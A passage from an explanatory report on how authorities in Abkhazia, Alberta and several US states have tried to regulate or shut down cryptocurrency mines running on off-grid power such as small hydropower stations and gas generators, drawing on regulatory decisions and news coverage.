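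Large miners could also avoid criminal charges, which applied only to mines using more than 300 kilowatts, or about 85 machines. (JAMnews gives the limit in kilowatt-hours, apparently meaning kilowatts.) The interior minister complained that whenever police found a farm of that size, several owners came forward and divided the power use among themselves, so each faced only an administrative penalty. He wanted to hold the property's owner or tenant responsible instead.

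Despite the harsh fine, mining remained a reasonable gamble for anyone who expected steady power, which helps explain why people kept doing it. The authorities identified 2,059 machines in 2024, according to Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining*. That is about one in six of the machines that the utility's estimate implies were running. At the earlier rate of fine, a miner caught with one machine would lose about 850,000 roubles, including the machine. With a one-in-six chance of being caught, his expected loss was about 140,000 roubles a year, whereas Beslan had hoped to earn 300,000.

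Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025) reports that the energy minister, Batal Mushba, said Abkhazia's electricity consumption had dropped from almost 3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2022, when mining peaked, to almost 2.1 billion. The difference is an average load of 103 megawatts, close to the 105 that the 30,000 machines counted in 2021 would have used. But mining was still using at least 40 megawatts in late 2024, so either there were more machines in 2022 than officials had counted the year before, or part of the fall came from something else, such as the rolling blackouts, which cut everyone's consumption.

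### The gap for small hydropower stations

Abkhazia's 2018 ban applied to mining on the networks of the "Unified Operator", the state's electricity distributor, but not to miners who used private power plants, according to Interfax's *Abkhaz Interior Ministry to set up special unit to counter cryptocurrency mining* (2024). The fines that parliament approved in 2021 were similarly limited to illegal electricity use and connection to the operator's lines, according to ForkLog's *Abkhazia approves fines and criminal liability for illegal mining*. In early 2025, JAMnews reported that people using separate capacity at small hydropower plants could still mine freely.

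A miner could therefore run his machines beside a small station on its output without breaking the law, as long as he drew nothing from Chernomorenergo. This is direct supply, or own generation if he also owns the station. Abkhazia had no equivalent to China's national notice of September 2021, which specifically forbade small hydropower companies to sell power to miners. There is no public count of such mines, and the utility's estimate of 40 to 45 megawatts excludes them because it covers only the common grid.

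On 16 December 2024 Abkhazia's parliament gave a first reading to a bill that would ban mining completely. Anyone who brought machines across the border, connected them to the grid and used more than 30 kilowatt-hours would face one to three years in prison. The limit again probably means 30 kilowatts, or eight or nine machines. Simply having machines would lead to confiscation and a fine of 50,000 roubles for up to five machines, or 20,000 roubles per machine for more than five.

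Under the existing rules, police had to show that a miner had connected to the state's network. To impose the bill's fines for possession, they would have needed only to find the machines, whatever powered them. According to Interfax, the prison terms still depended on a connection to the grid, so a miner at a hydropower station would have risked losing his equipment but perhaps not going to prison.

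Three days later, lawmakers met to discuss the ban. RFE/RL's *Lawmaker Shot Dead In Parliament Of Georgia's Breakaway Abkhazia*, citing local media, says that Adgur Kharazia drew a gun during a disagreement with Kan Kvarchia at the meeting and began shooting. Vakhtang Golandzia, who had tried to intervene, died, and Kvarchia was wounded in the arm. According to JAMnews, eyewitnesses described an argument over whether to ban mining entirely or allow it at small hydropower plants. JAMnews describes Kharazia as a fierce opponent of mining.

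The eyewitness reports are the only evidence that the exemption set off the shooting. The men may have had other quarrels, because Abkhazia was in political turmoil. Its leader had resigned a month earlier after protests over a Russian investment deal that Kvarchia had helped to defeat. Still, the reports suggest that the hydropower exemption mattered to some lawmakers and was not an oversight.

### Has Abkhazia banned off-grid mining since?

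JAMnews reported in early 2025 that the bill still awaited its second reading, and there has been no public report of one since. Meanwhile, a temporary ban prohibits anyone from importing mining equipment into Abkhazia or using it there until the end of 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Sochi customs officers prevent smuggling of mining equipment to Abkhazia* (2025). Taken literally, the ban includes machines at private hydropower stations.

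But news reports had described the earlier ban just as broadly. Alper wrote in autumn 2024 that Abkhazian law prohibited all forms of mining, a few weeks before Interfax explained that the law exempted private power plants. The current ban may have a similar exception that short news items omit. It is therefore uncertain whether mining at a small hydropower station is illegal today.

The ban on imports may matter more in practice, because it lets officials seize a machine regardless of where its electricity comes from. In September 2026 customs officers searched a house in Ochamchira and seized 19 machines, which they described as banned from entering Abkhazia. Only 10 were running, according to Apsnypress' *19 аппаратов для добычи криптовалюты изъяли в Очамчыре* (2026). The other nine were using no electricity, so a rule against illegal connections would not have applied to them. Customs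 officers could presumably seize machines at a hydropower station the same way, unless the owner could prove that they had arrived before the import ban.

The other raids that autumn were also small. Police found 45 machines at a private home in the village of Pakuash, according to Apsnypress' *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026). Apsnypress also reports that customs officers found 24 in the village of Jal on 14 September. At the end of November, police found three more in a flat in Tkuarchal, according to Caucasian Knot. Together with the 19 in Ochamchira, that makes 91 machines, which would have drawn about 320 kilowatts if all of them had been running. The machines in Pakuash and Jal were connected to the grid, and the three in Tkuarchal almost certainly were too, since they were in a flat.

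None of these raids took place at a hydropower station. Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia* reports that earlier in 2026, police found 49 machines in a barn in the same district as Ochamchira, running from an industrial transformer illegally wired to the grid. The raids don't show whether there are few mines at small stations or whether officials aren't looking for them because they put no strain on the grid.

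### Cutting the internet instead of the power

Abkhazia also tried to stop mining by blocking the websites that miners depend on, which in principle works however a mine gets its power. The communications regulator ordered internet providers to do this in December 2020. The block covered both domain names and IP addresses, but some miners switched to VPNs. When the regulator renewed the order in October 2021, it said it would start blocking VPNs as well.

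The regulator's chairman, Beslan Khalvash, said the blocks had saved a lot of electricity, but he acknowledged to Sputnik Radio that large farms could avoid local providers by using satellite links. The consumption figures don't support his claim of savings. According to the energy minister, mining and electricity use both peaked in 2022, after more than a year of these measures. The measures did not stop mining, though it might have grown faster without them.

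To curb cryptocurrency mining, the Abkhaz government's energy-security headquarters asked providers to shut down the internet across Abkhazia from midnight to 7 a.m. on 10 December 2024, according to Interfax's *Abkhazia to temporarily shut down Internet in Abkhazia to counter cryptocurrency mining* (2024). ForkLog's *Abkhazia Shuts Down Internet to Combat Illegal Mining* reports that the providers complied. Schools closed the same week to save power.

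The measure could have saved at most about 300,000 kilowatt-hours, if every mine on the grid had stopped for all seven hours. That is 3% of the roughly 10 million kilowatt-hours Abkhazia was using each day in the cold months. Miners with satellite links could have continued, and the rest could restart in the morning. According to Coinlive, the head of Chernomorenergo said about a week later that electricity consumption had not fallen, which he took as a sign that the farms were still working.

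Repeating the internet shutdown every night would have saved more electricity. But Avdaliani (2025), in *Occupied Abkhazia Faces Electricity Crisis*, reports that providers resisted night-time shutdowns because they would lose money, and that petrol stations, cash machines, shops and hotels also need a connection. Such shutdowns harm these businesses as well as miners, and miners can avoid the harm by buying a satellite dish.

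Kazakhstan's internet shutdown in January 2022 had a much clearer effect on miners, though they were not its target. It lasted longer, gave them no notice to prepare, and hit large mines that evidently had no working backup. A government that shuts down the internet without warning can probably stop many mines for a few days, including some with their own generators. Operators who have experienced one shutdown are likely to install a second connection. Kazakhstan's strategic mining rules now require miners to have two independent communication lines, which makes their mines more reliable but also harder to cut off.

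### When does a state stop tolerating off-grid mines?

Kazakhstan's quota exemption and lower tax suit a government that wants only to protect its grid. They are easiest to justify for a mine that burns flare gas at a remote oil well.

A small hydropower station in Abkhazia is a harder case, because one with a grid connection could supply Chernomorenergo instead. In January 2025 Abkhazia was relying on free electricity from Russia and still had six-hour power cuts, so a miner with a working turbine would have struggled to argue that his use of the power concerned no one else.

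Exemptions are also hard to police. A miner beside a hydropower station can run his machines on its output in the rainy season and draw from the grid when the river is low. To catch him, officials need meters on both the station and the mine, and honest inspectors to read them. Kazakhstan requires automatic meters and approved pools, which help to enforce the distinction between self-generated and grid power among licensed miners. Abkhazia's inspectors were already struggling to store the machines they had seized. A total ban would be simpler for them, because a customs officer can recognise a mining machine at the border but can't tell what will power it later.

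Pressure on an exemption can also come from outside the electricity system, as it did when Alberta withdrew its exemption for owners who use their own power. A state that has recovered from its shortage may want miners back on the grid, where it can charge them for electricity and disconnect them when it needs to. Kazakhstan's strategic mining rules are an early sign of this.

Neither government is documented to have shut down a mine that ran on its own generator. Kazakh law gave officials no reason to do so if the miner had a licence and paid tax. Abkhaz police had no clear legal basis for doing so until at least early 2025. The two cases are good evidence that operators can escape a ban by leaving the grid when the ban exists to protect the grid, but they provide almost no evidence about how hard it would be to stop those operators if the government decided to.

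## How did Alberta get a miner to switch off its own gas generators?

In 2021 the Canadian province of Alberta got a company to shut down three natural gas power plants that ran bitcoin mines on the same sites. At least two of the plants had no connection to the public grid, so the regulator, the Alberta Utilities Commission, could not stop them by disconnecting them. It issued written orders instead, and its published decisions make this the best-documented shutdown of off-grid computing. The first plant stopped running at night six days after the first order, but closing all three took more than eight months.

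### How the neighbours gave the plant away

The owner was Link Global Technologies, which later renamed itself Green Block Mining. In June 2020 it started a 3.5-megawatt plant near Kirkwall, in a thinly populated part of Alberta, and that August a 5-megawatt plant in Sturgeon County, near Edmonton. The Sturgeon plant had four generators and was the same size as the example site. It ran on gas from a plant on the same land, where another company, MAGA Energy, collected and compressed gas from several wells. These details appear in the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Link Global Technologies Inc* (2021), the main ruling in the case.

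Link Global had no approval for either plant, but it was open about its business. In November 2020, it announced that it had signed a contract for another 10 megawatts of bitcoin mining (Link Global Technologies, 2020). Its shares traded on a stock exchange, so any official could have read the announcement.

Complaints from neighbours started the investigation. Mugglehead reports that 10 households complained. Residents told CBC News that the noise was "like a plane engine warming up on the tarmac", according to Gizmodo's *A Bitcoin Mining Operation Started a Secret Power Plant*. The nearest house was about 510 metres from the Sturgeon plant, and the first row of homes in Greystone Manor was about 685 metres away.

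Link Global hired consultants to measure the plant's noise. Their second survey found that the plant exceeded the night-time limit at one house on four nights, by at most 1.7 decibels. Most people can barely hear a difference that small, but it broke the noise rules. The investigators also discovered that nobody had approved the plant.

### Who was using the power?

A power plant in Alberta normally needs the commission's approval. Until 2022, an owner could skip the application if the plant was under 10 megawatts and generated power solely for the owner's use. The plant also had to meet the noise limits, have no adverse effect on the environment and not directly and adversely affect anyone.

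The owner decided whether the plant met these conditions, and the commission might never learn that the plant existed. Bankes objected that this made a self-interested company the guardian of the public interest. Link Global admitted that it didn't know about the rules when it started the plants, so it hadn't made that judgement.

The "own use" condition was harder to apply because two companies shared each site. Link Global owned the generators, and Block One Technology owned the mining machines and bought the electricity. Their contract described them as independent contractors.

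Link Global argued that it and Block One were partners in practice. Block One's two founders owned about 10% of Link Global and sat on its board, and the bitcoin the machines mined went into a wallet that Link Global controlled. The commission rejected the argument because the law exempted a "person" who generated power for that person's own use. A corporation counted as a person, but a partnership between two corporations did not.

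Link Global bought Block One's machines on 8 March 2021, four days before the Alberta Utilities Commission's enforcement staff filed their case. The commission accepted that Link Global had been generating power for its own use since the purchase, although nothing at the sites had changed except who owned the machines.

A separate law governing the electricity market has a looser test. It exempts power that a property's owner or tenant uses on site, regardless of who owns the generator. Link Global therefore never had to offer its electricity to the provincial market, even while it was selling to Block One.

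The stricter test gives a regulator a reason to act against a company that sells off-grid power to someone else's computers. But the two companies can satisfy it by transferring ownership of the machines on paper, so it gives the regulator little lasting control over the computing.

### Six nights in March

The enforcement staff asked for the whole Sturgeon plant to be shut down at once. On 19 March 2021 the commission instead ordered Link Global to stop running it between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The company had to comply "immediately and in a safe manner" and send a letter confirming that it had. For the next few days, the commission knew little about what was happening at the site.

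| Date | At the site | What the commission learned |
|---|---|---|
| **19 March** | Link Global consults MAGA and stops one of the four generators | Nothing yet |
| **20 March** | More generators begin to stop | Link Global emails that the units will go off at 10 that night |
| **22 March** | The night shutdown is still incomplete | Enforcement staff pass on a resident's report that the plant is running at night |
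| **23 March** | The night shutdown is still incomplete | With no letter from the company, the commission demands one within 12 hours and announces an inspection |
| **25 March** | All four generators stop for the night | Inspectors visit at 2 p.m. and return at 9:45 p.m. to watch the shutdown |
| **8 April** | The plant is stopping every night | A lawyer's letter gives the first written confirmation |
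| **21 May** | No change | Link Global explains for the first time why the shutdown took several days |

The gas supply caused the delay. MAGA's wells produced slightly more gas than the generators burned, and the surplus went into a sales pipeline. With the generators off, the gas they would have burned had nowhere to go. At full power, they burned about 11,900 cubic metres over a nine-hour night.

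MAGA warned that a sudden stop could endanger its gas plant, so Link Global switched the generators off one at a time while trying to keep gas flowing into the pipeline. This didn't work, and MAGA had to shut down its entire gas plant every night. It is unclear whether the compressor, the pipeline or the sales contract caused the problem. Link Global said the nightly shutdowns kept the generators off from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., three hours longer than the order required.

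Shutting down an islanded site safely can therefore take time, because its fuel supplier may have no other customer for most of the gas. In an emergency the supplier might be able to flare the gas, but flaring needs the right equipment and creates its own pollution. MAGA also lost half of its daily production because of the order, although nobody had accused it of breaking a rule.

The commission later ruled that the gradual shutdown was acceptable because its order had allowed time to stop safely, but Link Global broke the order by failing to report what it was doing. The commission found that this breach lasted from 23 March to 8 April, and complained that it had to send staff to the site to find out whether the plant was off.

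Until the inspectors arrived, the best evidence of whether the generators were running came from a resident who could hear them at night. The generators could not run without MAGA's gas, so a commission with access to MAGA's gas meter could have checked remotely.

### Closing the plants over missing paperwork

The commission had planned a hearing for 14 April, but Link Global asked for more time, first to find a lawyer and then to negotiate. Meanwhile, it stacked hay bales around the Sturgeon generators. A new survey found the noise was within the night-time limit, so the original complaint no longer justified keeping the plant closed.

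On 19 August the commission checked both plants against the exemption's five conditions. Link Global had agreed to include Kirkwall in a partial settlement, although the original investigation had not covered that plant.

| Condition | Sturgeon | Kirkwall |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 10 megawatts** | Met | Met |
| **Owner's own use** | Met since 8 March 2021 | Met since 8 March 2021 |
| **Noise limits** | Met, with the hay bales | No sign of a breach, but no survey either |
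| **Nobody directly and adversely affected** | Not met, because neighbours had never had a chance to raise concerns | Met; the nearest home was 2 km away |
| **No adverse effect on the environment** | Not met, because the environment ministry had not approved the plant | Not met, for the same reason |

At full power, the generators were rated to emit 0.675 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, above the limit of 0.6. The Alberta Utilities Commission thought the effect would probably be negligible because Link Global ran them at 80 to 93% of capacity. But Link Global also needed either the environment ministry's approval for a plant of more than 1 megawatt or its confirmation that no approval was necessary, and it had not obtained either one.

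A plant had to meet every condition, so the commission ordered both to close. It didn't have to prove that either plant had harmed anyone, so missing paperwork was a quicker basis for closure than noise or pollution. Missing paperwork was also easier to fix. Kirkwall could reopen once Link Global produced the ministry's approval or confirmation, while Sturgeon needed a full application.

The commission set firmer reporting deadlines than it had in March, giving Link Global three days to report its progress and seven to confirm that each plant had stopped. The company seems to have met the second deadline. BeInCrypto reports that enforcement staff counted 364 days of operation at Sturgeon and 426 at Kirkwall, and both counts end on about 25 August.

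The August order covered the generators and left the owner free to move the mining machines elsewhere. The regulator explained that it "regulates utility matters, not Bitcoin mining", in a statement quoted in Vice's *Bitcoin Miner Facing $5.6M Fine for Starting Rogue Power Plant*.

### The plant that kept running

Link Global also had a third plant, in Westlock County. It had started six generators of 1.475 megawatts each there on 10 March 2021, two days before the enforcement staff filed their case, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Green Block Mining Corp* (2022). Their total capacity of 8.85 megawatts was more than that of Sturgeon and Kirkwall combined, but just under the 10-megawatt limit for the exemption.

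Link Global's Westlock plant ran throughout the proceedings over the company's other two plants. The Rocky Mountain Outlook reports that investigators opened a second case, about Westlock, three weeks after the August order. It is unclear how they learned of the plant. Link Global closed it on 30 November, after the enforcement staff asked the commission to order it shut. In the three months between the August order and the closure, the company was running more off-grid generation than the commission had made it switch off.

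Link Global admitted starting Westlock without checking its noise or its effect on the environment. The enforcement staff also accused the company of concealing its actions, but later withdrew this as a separate charge and proposed to raise it when the commission set the penalty.

The commission's orders had named individual sites, so Link Global could obey them while Westlock kept running. An order that covered every generator the company owned and required it to list them all would have made staying silent about Westlock much riskier, though it would still have depended on the company listing them honestly.

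### From $7.04 million to $346,500

In September 2021 the enforcement staff asked the commission to make Link Global give up what it had earned at Sturgeon and Kirkwall. They sought about 2 million Canadian dollars for the electricity and over 5 million for the bitcoin, according to CoinGeek's *Link Global faces major penalties from Alberta Utilities Commission*. The total was $7.04 million. (All amounts in the rest of this section are in Canadian dollars.)

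The commission needed audited accounts to work out the earnings properly, and the company failed to produce them for more than a year. In October 2023 its director, Kevin Ma, swore that the company had "never engaged in bitcoin mining" at any of its Alberta plants. The Rocky Mountain Outlook reports that the most recent records available showed about $520,100 in revenue from the plants.

Ma's statement is hard to reconcile with the company's 2021 statement to the commission that it had bought the machines and was using its own electricity. Both could be true if the company owned the machines but someone else mined with them. Each account suited the company at the time, because owning the machines helped it qualify for the exemption and not having mined reduced the earnings it might have to give up.

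The revenue figure also looks low. The three plants could have generated about 126,000 megawatt-hours at full power before they closed, allowing for the nights when Sturgeon was off. Revenue of $520,100 would then be about $4 per megawatt-hour, a small fraction of what miners usually pay. The plants may have run well below capacity, or the records may have covered only part of the period.

The commission approved a settlement on 21 December 2023, as a three-year legal time limit approached. The settlement set a penalty of $346,500 and up to $60,000 for the enforcement staff's legal costs, and barred the company from operating in Alberta again. The commission acknowledged that the $7.04 million claim might have been based on an incomplete understanding of the company's business and profits.

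By then the company was insolvent, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Decision on Application for Review and Variance of Decision 26379-D05-2023* (2024). It paid the legal costs and $140,000 of the penalty, then asked for a second extension and paid another $20,000 to show good faith. The commission refused the extension in March 2024, with $186,500 still unpaid, according to its *Decision on Application for Review and Variance* (2024).

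Even the full penalty is only about $3 per megawatt-hour the plants could have generated. A miner who expected to pay that two years after closing would have had little reason to wait for approval. The ban on operating in Alberta is more severe, but it may not stop the people behind the company from starting another.

### The end of the exemption

On 24 March 2022, the commission announced that it would abolish the own-use exemption. It had created the exemption for temporary, emergency and mostly remote plants that were unlikely to bother anyone, and was now receiving many enquiries about it. The change took effect on 25 April and applied only to new plants, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Bulletin 2022-04* (2022).

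Since then, anyone who wants to build a 1-to-10-megawatt plant for their own use has had to tell the commission its location, size and type. If the owner confirms that the plant meets the noise, environmental and neighbour conditions, the commission promises a decision within five business days. Owners don't have to submit supporting documents, but they must keep them in case of an audit.

This gives the commission a list of lawful self-powered sites with little burden on their owners. The list doesn't reveal miners who ignore the rules, as Link Global did, but it simplifies the case against them. A plant in this size range that started after the change and isn't on the list is illegal, so investigators no longer have to work out who owns which machines.

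Sturgeon County drafted its own rules after MAGA, Link Global's gas supplier there, proposed using up to 60 gas wells to power mining computers, according to St. Albert Today's *County council grills proponents on crypto law*. The draft applied to "data processing facilities", so it would have covered the computers as well as the generators.

### Other miners with their own gas

Noise led investigators to two more gas-powered plants. Avex Energy ran a 3.55-megawatt plant in the County of Stettler without approval from April to December 2021. The company shut it down when enforcement staff asked, without waiting for an order. CTV News' *Alberta Utilities Commission fines another unlicenced power generator mining bitcoin* reports that Avex was selling the power to bitcoin miners.

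According to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Settlement Agreement with Avex Energy Inc* (2024), Avex owed $241,477, most of which was money it had earned from the electricity. The total is about $12 for each megawatt-hour the plant could have generated, roughly four times Link Global's rate, even though Avex received a discount for cooperating. Avex had given the staff enough information to calculate its earnings, whereas Link Global hadn't, and its penalty included nothing for earnings. A regulator that relies on a company's own accounts can end up charging the more cooperative company more.

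In early 2022, Energy Sustain Services ran a power plant of almost 1.5 megawatts in Brazeau County, using gas from a well whose owner had suspended it. Neighbours complained on the first day, and the company stacked straw bales around the site. An investigator later found that the site was too loud, but the company faced no noise charge because nobody could tell whether the sound came from the generator or the mining machines. It was fined $10,000 for operating without approval.

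The company had wrongly believed that it qualified for an exemption for generators under 1 megawatt. A quieter generator with about a third of the capacity, or roughly 0.5 megawatts, later replaced the original. It was below the size at which a plant needs approval, but could still run all 87 of the site's mining machines, which would need about 0.3 megawatts at 3.5 kilowatts each. The case probably made the site quieter without reducing its computing capacity.

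The commission stopped a much larger project before it was built. Mojek Resources, an oil and gas company, wanted to install 18 gas turbines at one of its sites to supply a bitcoin mine with up to 96 megawatts, enough to power 19 sites like the example. The commission refused permission in March 2023, partly because Mojek had not properly consulted people living within 800 metres, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Gage Bitcoin Mine Power Plant* (2023).

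Ownership was the other problem. Mojek stated in its application that it would own both the power plant and the mine, but confirmed at the hearing that another company would own the mine. Mojek hadn't shown that this company would be an owner or tenant of the land. Unless it was, the mine would have to buy from the public grid and Mojek would have to sell its power through the provincial market. A lease might have solved this, as the sale of the machines had solved Link Global's problem.

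Refusing Mojek's application took less than eight months and required no inspection of a running site. Refusal was enough because Mojek applied before building. A 96-megawatt plant takes so long to build and needs so many turbines that starting without approval would be much riskier than it was for Link Global, which had four generators.

### What if an owner had refused?

None of these companies openly defied an order to stop. Link Global was publicly listed and hoped to win approval and reopen, so it had reasons to obey. The commission could issue orders and send inspectors, but the company's own staff switched off the generators. The Alberta cases show how a regulator can stop an islanded site whose owner complies, but not what would happen if the owner shut inspectors out and kept mining.

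The authorities could have put pressure on MAGA, the Sturgeon plant's gas supplier. The Alberta Energy Regulator, a separate agency that oversees oil and gas, had taken over Mojek's assets after a long record of violations. A similar takeover at a site like Sturgeon would give officials control of the fuel. This would be harder if the miner also owned the wells, because he could resist both regulators at once.

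Landowners can also force a miner out. An Alberta court ordered Persist Oil and Gas to remove its equipment from land in Rocky View County because its bitcoin mine breached the lease, according to CTV News' *Alberta judge orders oil and gas company to shut down Bitcoin mine*. It is unclear how that mine got its power, but a mine with its own generators would also need the landlord's permission, unless the miner owns the land.

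## What could American regulators do about mines that burned their own gas?

In the United States, miners who burn gas in their own engines usually need an air permit. Regulators can refuse the permit, attach conditions to it or punish miners who start without one. Pennsylvania caught an energy company setting up mines on two gas well pads without approval, then approved both. In June 2022, New York refused to renew the permit of a gas-fired power plant with its own mine. The plant kept running, and the state settled with its owner in November 2025.

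### From the well to the machines

An oil producer burns unwanted gas in a flare, a pipe with a flame at the top. A flare-gas miner uses the gas before it gets there:

1. Equipment at the well separates the oil, water and gas.
2. The miner connects a pipe to the gas line ahead of the flare and filters out liquids that could damage an engine.
3. An engine burns the gas and turns a generator.
4. Cables carry the electricity to containers of mining machines beside the well, and a satellite or mobile link connects the machines to a pool.
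5. Any gas that the engines can't use still goes to the flare.

Crusoe (2021), an American company that built its early business this way, either pays well owners for the gas or shares the mining proceeds with them. It can move the containers and engines to another well when the gas runs low.

A working flare also makes the mine easier to stop safely. An oil producer can send the gas to the flare within minutes, if the rules allow it, whereas Link Global's gas supplier in Alberta had to close its whole plant every night.

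### Why oil states often welcomed it

A flare-gas mine turns waste into income without using grid power. It can also reduce pollution, because an engine with a catalyst burns gas more cleanly than a flare. The North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality made this argument when it reviewed a permit for 43 engines that Crusoe planned to set up at other companies' wells to mine bitcoin. It expected emissions in the area to fall because the producers would flare less gas.

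Colorado gave producers a stronger reason to invite miners. Its rules require a well to shut down if the operator can't connect it to a gas pipeline or find another use for the gas, according to The Colorado Sun. At least half a dozen operators had brought mines to their wells as a result. The state's oil and gas commission and its air pollution division held a joint briefing to explain which regulations the companies had to follow.

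Some supporters also wanted miners to take over abandoned wells. Carleton's *Crypto Mining at Gas Wells Sparks Regulatory Headaches, Outcry in Northwestern Pennsylvania* describes a model bill from the Satoshi Action Fund, a small lobbying group. Under the bill, states would transfer liability for the wells to miners, along with federal money meant for plugging them. Legislators introduced it in Texas, Oklahoma and Mississippi.

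The environmental case for a mine is much weaker at an old gas well than at an oil well. An oil producer has to do something with the gas that comes up with the oil, but the owner of an idle gas well can leave the gas underground. A mine there creates new emissions and may also let the owner put off paying to plug the well.

### Who has authority over the site?

Several authorities can act against the same mine, each for its own reasons.

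| Authority | What it regulates | How it could stop the mine |
|---|---|---|
| **Oil and gas regulator** | Wells and flaring | Order the well closed |
| **Air regulator** | Engines and their exhaust | Refuse or revoke the air permit |
| **Landowner** | Use of the land under a lease | Enforce the lease |
| **Town or county** | Noise and land use | Enforce a local ordinance |

An oil and gas regulator has the most direct way to stop an islanded mine, which is to close the well, but that would also stop the oil, which the state may tax. If the state allows flaring, the regulator could instead tell the producer to cut off the miner and flare the gas, but that would bring back the waste the mine was supposed to prevent. In Colorado, cutting off the miner could also force the well to close, so the producer would have good reason to side with the miner.

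An air regulator can act against the engines without acting against the well, but it has to justify its decision on the basis of their pollution, even if the government's real objection is to the computing.

### What Crusoe had to accept in Montana

Crusoe can legally run its own engines at a site near Snowden, in eastern Montana, if it accepts the conditions in the Montana Department of Environmental Quality's *Montana Air Quality Permit #5316-00* (2024). The permit allows up to six gas engines of 2,500 horsepower each. At full power they could generate nearly 11 megawatts, enough for two sites like the 5-megawatt example. The gas comes from several well pads whose owner would otherwise flare it.

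Montana requires a permit for equipment that could emit more than 25 tons of any one pollutant in a year. Each engine has a catalyst that removes up to 90% of its nitrogen oxides. Without the catalyst, one engine running all year could emit about 36 tons of nitrogen oxides, so even a mine with a single such engine would normally need a permit.

Crusoe must test the engines' exhaust within 180 days of starting them and then at least every three years, or sooner if an engine has run for 8,760 hours. It must notify the department within 30 days of starting each engine, report on production every year and keep its records for five years. Inspectors may enter at any reasonable time. If Crusoe breaks the conditions, the department can fine it or revoke the permit.

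The permit also gives the site's coordinates. According to the department's environmental assessment, many of the other pollution sources nearby are similar generators for data centres.

The department estimated that all six engines running continuously would emit 22,500 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. To emit so little, they would have to turn almost 80% of the fuel's energy into motion, about twice the efficiency of gas engines. The true figure at full power would be closer to 50,000 tonnes. The engines' horsepower is a better starting point than the emissions estimate for working out how much computing the site could support.

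None of the permit's conditions applies to the computers. The permit lists the customer as a "data center", and the engines could power bitcoin machines or AI chips under the same conditions. Montana law also bars the department from refusing a permit based on its environmental assessment. If the engines meet the air rules, Crusoe gets its permit, which lasts until the department revokes or modifies it.

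The process took just over three months, from 30 August to 4 December 2024. The only public comment supported the project.

Two other Crusoe permits show how a permitted site can become harder to shut down. At another Montana site, the Montana Department of Environmental Quality limited the company to seven gas engines but considered allowing two diesel generators in addition to the three already there. The tanks would hold 7,000 gallons of diesel. If all five generators produced 500 kilowatts each, that fuel would run 2.5 megawatts of equipment for about 40 hours after someone closed the gas valve.

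The North Dakota permit covers a fleet of 43 engines that can be spread across many wells. If all of them were as large as those in Montana, they could power about 15 sites like the example. To use the permit against a particular mine, the regulator would have to know where each engine was.

### Diversified starts before it has permission

In 2022 Diversified Energy, which owns more oil and gas wells than any other American company, began turning two well pads in Elk County, Pennsylvania, into off-grid mines before the state had approved the engines that would power them. The wells, drilled in 2011, had sat idle for about a decade, so their gas would not otherwise have been flared. Diversified had no pipeline to carry the gas to buyers and wanted another way to earn money from it.

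| | Longhorn pad C | Longhorn pad A |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Jay Township | State game lands in Horton Township |
| **Wells** | Four | Two |
| **Application** | May 2022 | June 2022 |
| **Before approval** | Diversified installed equipment; neighbours reported engine noise | The mine ran for several weeks |
| **Approval** | May 2023 | December 2023 |
| **Outcome** | No closure reported | Inspectors found the mine gone in March 2025 |

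The state had evidence about pad C long before it acted. Carleton found that an inspector from Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection had reported in June 2022 that Diversified was installing mining equipment. Another inspection in August produced photographs of the trailers. Yet the department said it did not learn about the equipment until February 2023. Its well inspectors had apparently not told its air permit staff.

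When inspectors returned on 1 March 2023, they found two trailers of mining equipment, four small gas turbines to generate electricity, and an idle engine and generator, according to The Allegheny Front's *Violation at a Pennsylvania drilling site raises questions*. Diversified replied that it had the permits it needed or was exempt. After the department cited it for a violation, a vice-president argued that the engines provided "power for oil and gas operations". But Capital & Main's *In Rural Pennsylvania, Crypto Mining Offers a Lifeline for Dying Gas Wells* reports that Diversified's permit application linked the same models to mining.

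The mine at pad C was probably small. According to Carleton, the pad's four wells produced less than 90,000 cubic feet of gas in 2022, which would run the example site for two hours. The source probably meant less than 90 million cubic feet, because the industry usually reports gas in thousands of cubic feet. In that case, the wells could have supplied about 1.1 megawatts, enough for roughly 300 mining machines.

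The mine at pad A was already running when people discovered it. In the autumn of 2022, a hunter named Holly May heard a noise that she compared to standing next to an airplane at take-off. Capital & Main reports that the engines started in October. *Fracking-powered crypto mine in Pennsylvania shuts down without word to regulators*, a later article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the start to December, but the township's supervisors had been discussing the mine at their meetings since August.

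Diversified had told officials that it was installing "containers" with "computer equipment". The Pennsylvania Game Commission, which manages the land, asked for details on 1 September and still had no written answer more than four months later. A third agency thought the gas lease did not allow cryptocurrency mining. According to records, the agencies did not share what they knew with each other until July 2023.

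The Department of Environmental Protection cited Diversified for breaking air pollution and noise rules at pad A, then approved the mine in December 2023 without a penalty. Environmental groups had argued that the company's violations at 19 other sites should disqualify it. The department replied that Diversified had dealt with those violations satisfactorily.

The permit did restrict the mine somewhat. It set a noise limit, and the department said in 2024 that Diversified had not started running pad A full-time because the company had not installed the required soundproofing. The Game Commission had no authority over the engines, but it persuaded the company to switch off on the busiest hunting days.

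On 4 March 2025 a state inspector found empty sheds at pad A and no mining equipment. Diversified had left without telling the department. Six days after the inspection, the department cited the company for abandoning the wells and gave it until September to plug them. A company official answered that "technically the site isn't abandoned" because Diversified planned to produce gas there again. The Game Commission also said it did not consider the wells abandoned.

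It is unclear why the mine closed. PJ Piccirillo, a township supervisor, credits a 2023 local ordinance that required mines to be in enclosed buildings and limited their noise to 50 decibels at the property line. Mining had also become less profitable after the reward for each block halved in April 2024. If either explanation is right, the state's air permit did not close the mine.

Another company, Big Dog Energy, also started early. In January 2022 an inspector visiting its gas well in Clearfield County found that it had installed generators and data centres without permission. Robert Routh, a lawyer who opposed Diversified's permit, told Carleton that such sites are hard to count because they are remote and can move. Because Diversified had applied for a permit, the state at least had a location to inspect.

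### Greenidge and the permit that would not expire

The Greenidge power plant stands beside Seneca Lake in western New York and can generate about 107 megawatts. It burned coal until 2011. When its new owner applied to reopen it with natural gas, the company said it would supply the grid when demand was high. The state gave it a five-year air permit in September 2016.

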